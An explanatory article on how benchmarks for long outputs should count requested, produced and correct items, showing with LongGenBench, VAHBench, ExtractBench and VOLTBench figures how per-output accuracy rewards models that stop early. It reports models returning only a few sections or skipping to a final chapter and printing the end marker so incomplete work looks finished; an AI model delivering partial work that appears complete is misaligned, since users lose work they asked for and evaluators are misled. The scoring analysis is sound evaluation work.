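# Accuracy scored only on what a model produced: how short outputs mislead, and how to count, score and report them

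## Three counts and three ratios: what was requested, produced and correct

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. Many benchmarks for language models consist of short questions with a single answer, and the score is the share a model got right. Others require one long answer with many parts. In *LongGenbench* (Wu, Hee and colleagues, 2025), models had to design a 100-floor skyscraper with an entry for each floor, or keep a diary for all 52 weeks of a year. The tasks in *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) range from 5 chapters to 500.

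To turn such an answer into a percentage, a scorer divides the number of correct parts by either the number the model returned or the number the task asked for. The two results are the same if the model returns everything. If the task asks for 200 functions and the model writes only three, all correct, dividing by the number returned gives 100% and dividing by the number requested gives 1.5%. Either figure could appear in a results table labelled "accuracy".

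### The counts and the ratios

An item is the unit that a task asks for and a scorer checks, such as a row, a function, a chapter or a constraint. Three counts describe any answer: the number of items requested, the number produced and the number correct.

- N, the requested items: how many the task asked for.
- M, the produced items: how many the model returned, right or wrong.
- X, the correct items: how many of the produced items are right.

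X never exceeds M, and M exceeds N only if the model adds items beyond the request, which need a separate rule. Dividing the counts by one another gives three ratios.

- Per-output accuracy, X/M, is the share of produced items that are correct.
- Completion rate, M/N, is the share of requested items that the model produced. Some papers call it coverage.
- End-to-end accuracy, X/N, is the share of requested items that the model produced and got right.

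A short derivation connects them. Multiply X/N by M/M, which equals 1 whenever the model produced anything at all, and regroup the terms:

X/N = (X/M) × (M/N)

Neither factor exceeds 1, so end-to-end accuracy is never higher than the smaller of the two. Any two of the ratios determine the third, so the identity can be used to check published numbers. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, graded every answer to SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, as correct, incorrect or not attempted. An attempted question counts as a produced item here. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted 65.0% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right. The product is 28.9%, which matches the overall figure in the paper. GPT-4o attempted 99.0% and got 38.2% of all questions right, which implies that it got about 38.6% of attempted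 questions right. The paper prints 38.0% for this last figure, presumably in error.

The identity holds for a single response and for totals over many responses, but generally not for averages of per-response percentages. Suppose two tasks request ten items each. One response contains ten items, five of them correct, and the other contains two, both correct. Per-output accuracy averages 75% and completion averages 60%. Their product is 45%, but end-to-end accuracy averages 35%. Adding up the items before dividing removes the discrepancy, because 7/12 × 12/20 = 7/20, or 35%.

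### A three-floor building

An example in Wu and colleagues' appendix, adapted from a reviewer's comment on the paper, illustrates all three ratios. The task is to design a three-floor building under five constraints. Floor 1 must have a coffee shop and a reception desk, and every floor must have a washroom. The model puts a coffee shop and a washroom on floor 1, puts a washroom on floor 2, and stops.

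If each constraint counts as one item, the task has five items, so N = 5. Four of them concern the two floors that the model wrote, so M = 4. The answer meets three of those four but lacks the reception desk, so X = 3. Per-output accuracy is 3/4, completion rate is 4/5, and end-to-end accuracy is 3/5, the product of the other two. The paper calls per-output accuracy STIC-1 and end-to-end accuracy STIC-2.

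The paper gives this building a completion rate of 2/3 because it counts floors. That is a reasonable measure of how much of the building exists, but it can't be multiplied by the 3/4, which counts constraints. The identity holds only when all three ratios count the same items. Here 3/4 × 2/3 gives 1/2, while the share of requested constraints that are correct is 3/5. The results differ because the constraints are unevenly spread. Floor 1 has three and the other floors have one each, so leaving out a third of the floors loses only a fifth of the constraints.

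Even with one unit throughout, the choice of unit changes the result. The table below scores the same answer in three ways.

| Item | N | M | X | Per-output accuracy | Completion rate | End-to-end accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint, produced if the model wrote its floor | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 4/5 | 3/5 |
| Required facility, produced if the model listed it | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3/3 | 3/5 | 3/5 |
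| Floor, correct if it meets all its constraints | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The reception desk accounts for the difference between the constraint row and the facility row. A scorer who checks each constraint against the finished floors marks the missing desk as an error on floor 1. A scorer who checks only the facilities listed in the answer finds three out of three correct and records the desk as missing output. End-to-end accuracy is 3/5 either way, because the number requested and the number correct are the same. Per-output accuracy differs because it depends on whether the scorer counts the desk as wrong or missing. Long answers with gaps inside their sections leave a lot of room for this judgment.

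### Precision and recall

Per-output accuracy and end-to-end accuracy are the same idea as precision and recall, two standard measures from information retrieval, the study of search systems. In the terms used by *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the subject:

- Precision, here X/M, measures how correct a model is when it makes a claim.
- Recall, here X/N, measures how much of the desired truth the model actually outputs.

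The usual formulas for precision and recall use different counts. The documentation of *precision_recall_fscore_support*, a function in the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, defines precision as tp/(tp + fp) and recall as tp/(tp + fn). True positives (tp) are the correct items, X. False positives (fp) are the items the model returned and got wrong, so tp + fp is M. False negatives (fn) are the requested items the model omitted or got wrong, so tp + fn is N. The function's documentation does not name completion rate alongside these two ratios, but it can be calculated by dividing recall by precision.

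In *ListQA*, a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) work through two model answers that show how much precision and recall can differ. One question asks which films won a certain award over a span of years. The reference list has four films, and the model returns four names, three of them right, so precision and recall are both 3/4. Another question asks in which years works performed by Dua Lipa were nominated for a choreography award, and for which work. The reference list again has four entries, but the model returns two, both right, so precision is 2/2 and recall is 2/4. The second answer has fewer correct entries but higher precision, and Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran remark that the perfect score "masks" the missing half. Their separate score for list formatting gives zero to any list of fewer than three elements, to keep very short lists from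 earning full marks.

A short list means slightly different things in different benchmarks. In ListQA, the prompt gives only a range of three to ten elements, so N is the length of a reference list that the model cannot see. A model may return two entries because it cannot recall any more. In the skyscraper task, the prompt gives the number of floors, so a model that stops at floor 60 has left out floors it was explicitly asked for. The completion rate is calculated the same way in both tasks, but a low rate is plainly a failure to follow the instruction only in the skyscraper task.

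### What per-output accuracy is good for

End-to-end accuracy covers both kinds of failure, so there is a case for reporting it alone. Wu and colleagues considered reporting only STIC-2 because it may be easier to understand and gives a more complete picture. For their structured tasks, such as libraries of Python functions, He and colleagues divide the number of correct chapters by the number required (X/N).

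X/N merges failures that have different causes. Suppose one model writes all 100 floors of a skyscraper and gets 60 right, while another writes 60 floors, all of them right, and stops. Both have an end-to-end accuracy of 60%, but the first has 60% per-output accuracy and 100% completion, while the second has 100% per-output accuracy and 60% completion. The model that stopped might need only a prompt to continue, or a task split into smaller requests, whereas asking the other model for more text would not fix its 40 wrong floors. Wu and colleagues likewise note that a low STIC-2 for their building can come from wrong floors or missing ones, and that the completion rate and STIC-1 are both needed to tell which.

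Some users also care more about one ratio than the other. A Stanford NLP textbook page on information retrieval contrasts people browsing the web, who want every result on the first page to be relevant but don't care about seeing every relevant document, with paralegals and intelligence analysts, who want as many of the relevant documents as possible and will tolerate irrelevant results. Per-output accuracy is close to the right measure for someone who will use whatever comes back and can do without the rest. Someone who asked for 200 functions because a program needs all of them is in the same position as the analysts.

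### What happens when the output shrinks

The main problem with using per-output accuracy, X/M, as the only score is that it does not fall when M shrinks. Suppose that every item has the same chance p of being right, and that where the model stops does not depend on the items' difficulty. The expected value of X/M is then p, whether the model returns 200 items or three. The expected value of X/N is p × M/N, which falls in proportion to M. X/M also varies more when M is small. If p is 0.7 and the items are independent, a model that returns three items gets them all right about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), while a perfect score on 200 items is practically impossible.

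Per-output accuracy can also rise as the output shrinks. If an answer loses k items, j of them correct, its per-output accuracy changes from X/M to (X − j)/(M − k). This is an increase exactly when j/k is lower than X/M, that is, when the removed items were less accurate than the whole answer. End-to-end accuracy falls by j/N, so it can never rise. The Stanford NLP page describes the same relationship from the other direction: as a system retrieves more documents, recall never decreases, but precision usually decreases in a good system.

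Research on selective classification, in which a model may decline to answer when its confidence is low, shows how far this can go. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) considers a model that would be right on a share *a* of all inputs if it answered every one. If the model could tell perfectly which of its answers are right, it could score 100% on the answers it keeps, as long as it keeps no more than a share *a* of them. If it keeps a larger share *c*, its best possible score is *a*/*c*. The table applies this limit to a model that would get 60 out of 100 items right.

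| Items kept (M) | Correct (X) | Per-output accuracy | End-to-end accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 60% | 60% |
| 80 | 60 | 75% | 60% |
| 60 | 60 | 100% | 60% |
| 30 | 30 | 100% | 30% |
| 3 | 3 | 100% | 3% |

The model has the same ability in every row. Real selectors do worse than this limit, sometimes much worse. Holding back a doubtful answer can be right where errors have serious consequences. But the standard evaluation in that field plots accuracy against coverage, so a reader can see how much the model left out, which X/M alone doesn't show.

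Stopping early can raise a model's score even if the model doesn't choose its items by confidence, because the beginning of an answer tends to be easier than the rest. Wu and colleagues found that models from 2024, including Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini, followed instructions well early in a long answer and progressively less well after about 4,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). A model with this pattern that stops at a quarter of the requested length is scored only on its best quarter, while one that finishes is also scored on its weakest pages.

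When a model returns an empty answer, M = 0 and per-output accuracy is 0/0, which is undefined, so its value depends on a convention. By default, scikit-learn returns 0 and raises a warning, but a user can change the value to 1, or to "not a number", which leaves the case out of the average. Suppose nine of ten responses have a per-output accuracy of 80% and the tenth is empty. The average is 72% if the empty response counts as 0, 80% if it is left out, and 82% if it counts as 1. Rabanser and Papernot set accuracy to 0 when a model accepts nothing. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) asks models to find every faulty row that could affect an answer. It treats an invalid submission as an empty one, which stays in the denominator of its main discovery rate and counts as a failure. End-to-end accuracy needs no such convention,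 because an empty answer scores 0/N, which is zero.

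## How a model that stops early can rank first

Because per-output accuracy doesn't count missing items, a model that stops early can outrank one that finishes the task. In the published results for the longer version of LongGenBench, the benchmark with the 100-floor skyscraper task, the model with the highest per-output accuracy wrote about 7% of what the prompts asked for.

### The winner on LongGenBench

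Wu and colleagues built the benchmark from four scenarios: a diary, a restaurant menu, a skyscraper and a city plan. Each has a short version, which calls for about 16,000 tokens of output, and a long version, which calls for about 32,000. The short diary and menu need an entry for every week of a year, and the long ones need an entry for every day. The skyscraper grows from 100 floors to 300, and the city from a 10 × 10 grid of blocks to a 19 × 19 grid.

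Every prompt also contains seven instructions about what must appear where. Five concern a single place, such as an aerial gym on floor 34. One covers a range, such as a shopping mall on floors 1 to 9, and one recurs, such as a small garden on every tenth floor from the 20th. The scorer turns these into a list of checks and looks for the matching floor, week or block in the answer. If the answer contains it, a judge model (a language model that grades another model's output) assesses whether the required feature is there. If the answer doesn't contain it, the scorer skips the check.

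STIC-1, the benchmark's per-output accuracy, excludes skipped checks from its denominator, while STIC-2, its end-to-end accuracy, includes them. The completion rate (CR) is the share of floors, weeks or blocks that the model wrote. Wu and colleagues multiply CR by STIC-2 to get a combined score, wAvg.

Eleven open models, most of them from 2024, have results on the long version. The table shows five, with their ranks among all eleven.

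| Model (32K version) | CR | STIC-1 | Rank | STIC-2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-8x7B | 7.4% | 62.9% | 1 | 6.0% | 9 |
| Phi-3-mini | 7.4% | 46.9% | 2 | 2.4% | 10 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 63.1% | 43.3% | 3 | 26.3% | 1 |
| Qwen2-72B | 66.2% | 34.4% | 7 | 21.7% | 2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 77.6% | 28.9% | 11 | 20.6% | 3 |

The top two models on STIC-1 rank ninth and tenth on STIC-2. Llama3.1-8B, which wrote more of the task than any other model, ranks last on STIC-1 and third on STIC-2. Of the 54 pairs of models that do not tie on STIC-1, 28 change order when the denominator changes, about as many as would be expected if the two rankings were unrelated.

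The choice of ratio also affects comparisons between the two versions. From the short version to the long one, STIC-1 rose for all eleven models, while STIC-2 fell for ten of them. A reader who saw only STIC-1 would conclude that models follow instructions better when the task is twice as long. FILM-7B, the one model whose STIC-2 did not fall, is also the only one whose completion rate rose, from 36.0% to 37.4%.

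Some models fell short by writing only the floors the instructions mentioned, and others by stopping after the first part. According to Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o detected that the output would be long and gave only a few examples.

GPT-4o appears only in the short version, because it could not write more than 16,000 tokens at a time. It beats Qwen2-72B on STIC-1, 42.9% to 29.7%, but loses on STIC-2, 24.4% to 27.1%. This reversal is less certain than the one at 32K, because Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, a critique of several ways of testing instruction following, quotes a STIC-2 score of 24.0% for Qwen2-72B, perhaps from another version of the paper. GPT-4o would still lead narrowly if that score were correct.

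Wu and colleagues' own illustration has a similar problem. In the appendix where they consider keeping only STIC-2, they compare Qwen2-7B with Llama3.1-8B on the short version. Qwen2-7B typically stopped at around floor 60 of 100, and Llama3.1-8B at around floor 93. The appendix gives Qwen2-7B the higher STIC-1 (27.9% against 23.4%) and the lower STIC-2 (16.1% against 22.0%). But the main results table gives Qwen2-7B 23.3% and 13.5%, and with those figures Llama3.1-8B leads on both. The appendix's explanation is sound, but this pair illustrates it only if the appendix's figures are right.

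### The condition for a reversal

Suppose model A has a higher per-output accuracy than model B. End-to-end accuracy is per-output accuracy times completion rate, so B overtakes A exactly when

accuracy of A × completion of A < accuracy of B × completion of B.

Dividing both sides by the accuracy of B and the completion of A gives

(accuracy of A ÷ accuracy of B) < (completion of B ÷ completion of A).

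B must therefore lead A in completion by a larger ratio than A leads B in accuracy. At 32K, Phi-3.5-8x7B was 1.45 times as accurate as Llama3.1-70B on what it wrote, but Llama3.1-70B completed 8.5 times as much.

The condition also limits how far a leader can fall in the ranking. If A completed 90% of a task, B can complete at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as much, so B can overtake A only if B's accuracy is more than nine-tenths of A's. If A completed only 7.4%, a rival that finished the task could overtake it with less than a tenth of A's accuracy.

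The ratios must all count the same items, as they do in the three-floor building example. At 16K, GPT-4o's STIC-1 is 1.44 times Qwen2-72B's, while Qwen2-72B's CR is only 1.40 times GPT-4o's. By those figures GPT-4o should also lead on STIC-2, but the table shows Qwen2-72B ahead. The discrepancy arises because CR counts floors, weeks and blocks, whereas the STIC scores count checks. Dividing STIC-2 by STIC-1 gives the completion rate in checks, which is about 57% for GPT-4o and 91% for Qwen2-72B. Qwen2-72B's rate is 1.60 times GPT-4o's, which is enough to outweigh GPT-4o's 1.44-fold lead on STIC-1.

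In a table with many models, reversals are common if completion varies by a larger ratio between models than per-output accuracy does, and if the models that complete the most are not also the most accurate. On LongGenBench at 32K, the highest per-output accuracy (STIC-1) is 2.2 times the lowest, while the highest completion rate (CR) is 14 times the lowest, and 52% of pairs reverse. At 16K, the spread in STIC-1 is about the same, but the highest CR is less than nine times the lowest, and 31% of pairs (24 of 77) reverse.

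### Agents that make long videos

The LongGenBench models are old, but the same pattern appears with agents from 2026. *VAHBench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could turn a written brief into a finished series of short drama episodes. The five briefs ranged from three one-minute episodes to six five-minute ones. Each of 12 agent systems ran every brief once with each of four language models, for 240 runs in total. All runs used the same image and video generators, so the differences come from how the agents planned the work and assembled the clips.

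The benchmark scores completeness (C) and quality (Q) separately. For C, the scorer counts the seconds of genuine footage in each episode, excluding frozen, blank and repeated stretches, and compares the total with the length requested. An episode within about 5% of its target gets full marks, and larger gaps lower the score progressively. Missing episodes score zero and stay in the average, so a model that produces only one of three episodes, even perfectly, gets a C of 0.333. Forty genuine seconds for a 60-second episode score 0.417, and stretching the same footage to 59 seconds by repetition lowers the score to 0.316. C is therefore stricter than a plain completion rate.

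Q covers only the footage that the agent delivered. It combines three scores between 0 and 1:

- specification: whether the video has the right format and meets the checkable demands of the brief
- consistency: whether characters keep the same face and cuts are continuous
- plausibility: whether physical contact looks right, the sound is clean and the subtitles match the speech

Q is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a very low score on any one of them lowers Q sharply. The total score is S = 100 × C × Q^(3/4) × P^(1/4), where P measures how reliably the agent completed its production tasks and how honestly it reported on them. C, Q and P each have a floor of 0.05.

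In one run on the shortest brief, with the language model GLM-5.2, OpenAI's agent Codex scored higher on quality than Anthropic's Claude Code, 0.597 to 0.494, but much lower on completeness, 0.244 to 0.933. The pattern also holds on average over all 20 runs of each system. Codex averaged 0.616 on quality and 0.136 on completeness, and Claude Code averaged 0.513 and 0.814. Among the 12 systems, the two with the highest quality, OpenClaw and Codex, rank ninth and eleventh on completeness. Claude Code with an added library of editing tools has the highest completeness and the lowest quality.

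Zhang and colleagues then compared every pair of systems that ran with the same language model on the same brief. Using the three language models that all 12 systems shared gave 990 comparisons, 978 of them without a tie. In 545 of the 978 (55.7%), the system with better-looking footage (higher quality) had delivered less of the series (lower completeness). The rank correlation between the two scores was -0.033, so quality was almost no help in predicting completeness.

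A reversal requires two systems to rank in opposite orders on C and Q, and the difference in completeness (C) to be the larger one. The difference in completeness usually was larger. The total score S correlated with C at 0.956, so the final ranking was close to a ranking by completeness. This is partly because the formula gives C more weight than Q, and partly because C varied more. The highest system average for C was nearly seven times the lowest, while for Q it was less than twice the lowest.

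Two features of Q favour short deliveries more than a simple share of correct items would. When a check applies to each episode, Q keeps the worst episode's result, so each extra episode can lower the score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this can make Q stricter for longer series. They also note that static footage with little variety can score well on consistency. Codex's lead over Claude Code comes entirely from consistency, where it scored 0.939 to Claude Code's 0.295, while Claude Code scored higher on specification and plausibility. Some of the disagreement between C and Q may therefore come from how Q is calculated rather than from the quality of the footage.

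### The same systems on short and long documents

*ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of document extraction, comes close to a controlled test of the condition because it scores the same systems in the same way on tasks of different lengths. It tests 14 systems on 370 business documents, each with a list of fields to extract, and compares the returned values with the correct ones. It reports precision (per-output accuracy) and recall (end-to-end accuracy) by document length. The table shows five of the systems as they stood in mid-2026.

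| System | Precision, up to 10 pages | Recall, up to 10 pages | Precision, over 50 pages | Recall, over 50 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 96.6% | 96.5% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 96.0% | 95.5% | 94.0% | 78.6% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 90.2% | 90.2% | 89.4% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88.2% | 87.7% | 83.7% | 26.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 77.4% | 78.2% | 71.2% | 33.7% |

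On short documents, 13 of the 14 systems have a recall within 1.5 points of their precision. Completion hardly varies, so only 2 of the 91 pairs of systems change order between precision and recall. On documents of more than 50 pages, some systems returned nearly every record while others stopped partway through long lists, and 13 pairs change order. For example, Codex leads Claude Code on precision but trails it by nine points on recall, and Gemini 3.5 Flash leads GPT-5.4 Nano by 12.5 points on precision but trails it by seven on recall.

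Gemini 3.5 Flash's precision fell by 4.5 points from short to long documents, while its recall fell by 61 points. In a table that reported only precision, the model would appear to handle long documents well.

The number of reversals depends partly on how the benchmark treats empty answers. Zhang and colleagues scored them as zero on both precision and recall. Leaving them out of the precision average would have raised precision, but not recall, for systems that failed on whole documents.

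### When the ranking stays the same

LlamaExtract Agentic Plus ranks first in ExtractBench on both precision and recall, for short and long documents alike, so first place does not depend on the denominator. The company behind the benchmark sells this product, which is a reason for some caution about its lead, but the reversals described above are between other companies' systems.

*SearchOS-V1* (2026) introduces a system for filling in large tables with information from the web and tests it on WideSearch, a benchmark for that task. The system had higher precision and recall than the methods it was compared with, so it ranks first with either denominator. Most of its gain over those methods was in recall. Its precision was 83.9% and its recall 79.7% when each cell counted as an item. Precision was 59.0% and recall 55.8% when each row counted as an item and one wrong cell made the whole row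 wrong. These results come from the system's developers.

Reversals are also unlikely when all the models return nearly everything. In *Ko-WideSearch*, Jeong (2026) tested 20 web agents on 228 tables about Korean subjects, such as a list of every airline of a certain type with its parent company, launch year and fleet size. Jeong scored them with F1, which combines precision and recall. One agent scored 92.8 for listing the right entries but only 53.7 for rows in which every cell was correct. It found nearly all the entries but got details wrong in many of them. With so few rows missing, the choice of denominator makes little difference.

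## Checking a published table that does not state its denominator

LongGenBench, VAHBench and ExtractBench all publish enough figures for a reader to compare quality with completeness. Many results tables have only a single accuracy column, and the caption doesn't state whether the denominator is the number of items requested or the number produced. Readers can often work this out from the reported accuracy, because a share of a known number of items can take only certain values.

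VOLTBench, a benchmark by He and colleagues with tasks of 5 to 500 sections, is a good test case. The arithmetic suggests that a model with one very high score did nearly the whole task, although He and colleagues warn that the score is misleading because the model returned almost nothing.

### What VOLTBench reports

He and colleagues built the benchmark to measure how much a model's output varies when it answers the same prompt several times. Four tasks call for free writing (stories, diaries, customer-service dialogues and building designs), and four call for structured output (Python functions, mathematical formulas, user profiles and company profiles). The prompt gives the number of sections, which are chapters in the story task and functions in the code task, and tells the model not to stop before it has finished them all.

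Each row of the main results tables combines one writing task with one structured task, usually the story and the code. A judge model scores the writing. The score for the structured task is Structured Content Accuracy (SCA), and its formula makes it an end-to-end accuracy. Each row also gives a mean section count, but it is unclear from the caption which task the count describes.

When asked for 200 sections, Llama3.1-8B has an SCA of 99.7% and a mean section count of 2.67. He et al. attribute this accuracy to "a trivial output of only two to three sections". They say the same of Qwen2.5-7B, which scores 99.8% when asked for 100 sections but produces about ten, according to the table. In both cases they treat SCA as accuracy over only the sections produced. Under the formula, however, a model that wrote three functions out of 200 could score at most 1.5%.

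### Which denominator fits

A reader can test the two readings by multiplying each score by each candidate denominator and checking whether the result is a possible number of correct functions. GLoBo, in the last row, is the paper's own method for making a model (here Qwen2.5-7B) continue to the next section instead of stopping.

| Model | Sections requested | SCA | Sections listed | SCA × requested | SCA × listed |
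|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 100 | 3.0% | 2.00 | 3.0 | 0.06 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 200 | 1.5% | 2.00 | 3.0 | 0.03 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 500 | 0.6% | 2.00 | 3.0 | 0.01 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 200 | 99.7% | 2.67 | 199.4 | 2.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 99.8% | 10.33 | 99.8 | 10.31 |
| GLoBo | 100 | 100% | 88.00 | 100.0 | 88.00 |

Claude-3.5-Sonnet's score falls by a factor of five between 100 and 500 sections, but multiplying each of its three scores by the number requested gives three correct functions. The table reports a standard deviation of 0.0% for all three scores, so the model got three functions right in every run. It probably wrote three functions and stopped, although the score alone can't rule out that it also wrote some wrong ones.

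Dividing by the two sections listed can't produce these scores. A run with two items can score only 0%, 50% or 100%, so an average of 3.0% would require a mix of zeros and higher scores, and the standard deviation would be well above zero.

The denominator has to fit every row of the table. GLoBo's score of 100% with 88 sections is possible as per-output accuracy, and He and colleagues read it that way, but that denominator does not fit the Claude-3.5-Sonnet row.

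Scores on the shorter tasks also suggest that the denominator is the number of functions requested. Most SCA values appear to be averages over five runs. If so, and if the denominator is the number requested, one correct function adds 4 percentage points to the average at 5 sections, 2 at 10, 1 at 20, 0.4 at 50 and 0.2 at 100. All 45 scores at these lengths from the nine models other than GLoBo are exact multiples of those steps. For example, Claude-3.5-Sonnet's 11.2% at 50 sections is 28 correct functions out of 250. If the denominator were the number of functions each model produced, some scores should fall between the steps, unless every model had finished every task.

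DeepSeek-V3's scores suggest a smaller problem with the denominator. It scores 80%, 90% and 95% at 5, 10 and 20 sections, with no variation between runs. These scores equal 4 out of 5, 9 out of 10 and 19 out of 20, always one function short. The prompt for the code task ends with a finished first function as an example. DeepSeek-V3 may have continued from the second function, and the scorer may have counted only what the model wrote. In that case, only a model that copied out the example could score 100%.

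### Whether the columns describe the same outputs

The formula explains the SCA column but makes the section counts harder to explain. Claude-3.5-Sonnet can't have written three correct functions in an answer with two sections. Llama3.1-8B's 99.7% is impossible with two or three sections under either denominator. Its mean of 2.67 and the standard deviation beside it fit three runs with 3, 3 and 2 sections. Per-output accuracy for those runs could be 100%, but one wrong section would lower the average to 88.9% or less. End-to-end accuracy could not exceed 1.5%.

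The sections listed are therefore not the functions the score was based on. The number of runs also differs. Three runs can average 2.67 sections, but five can't, because the average of five whole numbers is always a multiple of 0.2.

The counts most likely come from the story task. The length scores in the same rows imply a target of 200 words per section, and only the story prompt sets a word count. Llama3.1-8B's mean length at 200 sections is 301 words, which is enough for two or three short chapters but far too little for 199 functions. The appendix on the code task also describes the model's control over the number of functions as nearly perfect in the simple English version, which these tables use.

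According to the appendix, the model LongWriter-8B kept to the requested number of story chapters up to 500, but the table for that length lists 16.5 sections. The figures and tables may come from different runs, or the program that counts sections may miss some. Either explanation leaves some doubt about where the counts come from, but neither makes them the right denominator for SCA.

Llama3.1-8B's result can be reconstructed. An average of 99.7% over five runs of 200 functions means 997 correct out of 1,000. The reported standard deviation is 0.6 percentage points, and only one set of whole numbers gives both figures: four runs with all 200 functions correct and one with 197. This assumes that the formula is the one used in the paper and that the score averages five runs, as the shorter tasks suggest.

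The mix-up would also affect a comparison between tasks. He and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B produced nearly eight times as much when the structured task changed from code to mathematical formulas, based on a rise in its section count from 10.33 to 79.33. Its SCA hardly changed, from 99.8% to 99.4%. But the writing task in the row also changed, from stories to diaries. If the section counts describe the writing task, the model wrote more diary entries than chapters and did about equally well on code and formulas.

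The Phi-3.5 result on LongGenBench showed that the risk He and colleagues describe is real, but Llama3.1-8B's 99.7% is probably not an example of it. Counting the functions produced in each run would show whether it is. According to the paper, the code, benchmark and analysis scripts will be released on acceptance. On 21 November 2026, its conference page had no code link or correction, and there appears to be no public repository.

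### Steps for checking any table

*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) presents a general version of this check for systems that sort items into two classes. The method takes the size of each class and searches for whole-number counts of correct answers that would together give all the reported scores, allowing for rounding. If no such counts exist, either a score or the assumed description of the experiment is certainly wrong. If some counts fit, the scores are possible but not necessarily right.

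The search software's example, in *mlscorecheck* (2023), uses a test set of 100 positive and 1,000 negative items. At least one combination of counts fits the example's three scores. If a user enters 110 positive items by mistake, no combination fits, so the search can expose a wrong denominator.

Fazekas and Kovács had earlier used a similar approach to estimate how many pixels researchers included when testing programs that find blood vessels in retinal images. They later refined it and applied it to more than 100 papers. Most of the rankings in those papers were based on figures that are not directly comparable, even though the researchers had used the same test images.

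For a benchmark that asks for many items, the check has six steps.

1. Find the formula. Look in the methods section, the appendix and any published scoring code. If the authors' comments on the results imply a different denominator, keep both as candidates.

2. Multiply the score by each candidate denominator, and allow for rounding. A score of 3.0% on 100 items means between 2.95 and 3.05 correct items. If the score is an average over several runs of the same length, multiply by the number of runs as well to get the total.

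3. Look for whole numbers and impossible values. The whole-number test works only if one item changes the score by more than the rounding step. With five runs of 200 items, one item changes the average by 0.1 points, so any score with one decimal place will pass. Standard deviations and upper limits are more useful there. The test also doesn't apply if the scorer gives partial credit.

4. Check that the columns describe the same outputs. They should come from the same task and the same runs, and should count the same kind of item. The number of correct items can't exceed the number produced, so a row that breaks this rule has an error or mixes two sets of outputs.

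5. Compare the results across requested lengths. If the score times the number requested stays constant, the model probably stops at about the same place each time. Repeated values deserve a second look too. At 20 sections, LongWriter-8B and GLoBo have the same length accuracy, section count and standard deviation of that count, although their mean lengths are 3,713 and 4,235 words. One row may contain figures copied from the other.

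6. Ask the authors for the raw counts: the items requested, produced and correct in each response.

A reader can also work out what a model would score if the scorer recognised none of its answers, and compare that with the published scores. Cao, Gang and Veluri (2026), in *What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure*, did this for FLARE, a set of financial tasks. One task asks questions about news headlines, and its scorer looks for answers that are exactly "Yes". Nine of the 34 published scores match, to four decimal places, the score for a model that never gives that exact answer. Such a model might have answered "No" every time, or answered in a form the scorer couldn't read.

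Agreement between scoring methods can mislead for the same reason. Cao and colleagues compared five rules for extracting an answer from a model's text, across 46 combinations of model, task and prompt format. The rules always agreed in ten of these combinations, but in four of the ten this was only because hardly any outputs contained a recognisable answer. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend publishing coverage, here the share of outputs with a recognisable answer, beside the score.

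## Fixing the number requested and counting what came back

Readers of a published table may have to work out its denominator, but the people who run a benchmark can set it before any model answers. If a task has a definite list of items, such as table rows, numbered floors or the fields of a form, they only need to write the list, match each returned item to an entry on it, and count the matches. A later section describes a different method for answers with no fixed list of items.

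### Setting N before the run

N should come from the prompt or from a reference answer. The number of records returned, the highest chapter number and a closing line such as "all 40 chapters are complete" all come from the model's output, so none of them can be used as the denominator.

The easiest case is a prompt that fixes the number. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark also called *LongGenBench* but unrelated to the skyscraper task. It uses T prompts, each containing K different ordinary test questions, so N is K × T. GPT-4o received 20 prompts of 35 school maths problems each, so its N was 700. It solved 75.6% of them, compared with 91.1% when it answered one problem at a time. Claude 3 Haiku received 30 problems per prompt, so its N was 600. Every model's accuracy fell towards the end of the answer, so the shorter list probably helped Haiku a little. A fair comparison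 needs the same N for every model.

If the prompt gives no number, N is the length of the reference answer. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested web agents on filling in large tables. One task is to list every concert on Taylor Swift's tours between January 2010 and May 2025, and its reference table has 533 rows. A reference of this size can be wrong. When ten people each worked alone on two of the tasks, with any tools and as much time as they wanted, only 20% of their tables were perfect. Wong and colleagues therefore had several annotators search and revise repeatedly to produce each reference. If the reference still lacks a real row, N is too low, and the scorer will count that row as invented when a model returns it.

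Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem for the longest lists in their ExtractBench by preparing the records first and then printing them as a document that imitates a real filing. N is therefore exact however long the list is.

The definition of N also has to specify what is being counted. A different benchmark with the same name, *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), has models fill in forms from 35 documents. There, N is the number of fields in each form, not the number of values that go into them, so a paper with 200 citations adds no more to N than one with 20. Six research papers contribute 96 fields but contain 1,998 values, mostly in long lists such as citations.

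If the prompt includes a worked example, such as the finished first function in VOLTBench's code task, it should state whether the model is meant to repeat the example. N should include the example only if the model is meant to repeat it.

### Matching by key

He and colleagues show a model's answer to a VOLTBench prompt that asked for 40 sections. The model wrote chapters 1 to 10, skipped to chapter 40, and printed the end marker specified in the prompt. A program that reads the highest chapter number would record 40 out of 40, and so would one that looks for the end marker. The model wrote 11 chapters, so the completion rate is 27.5%.

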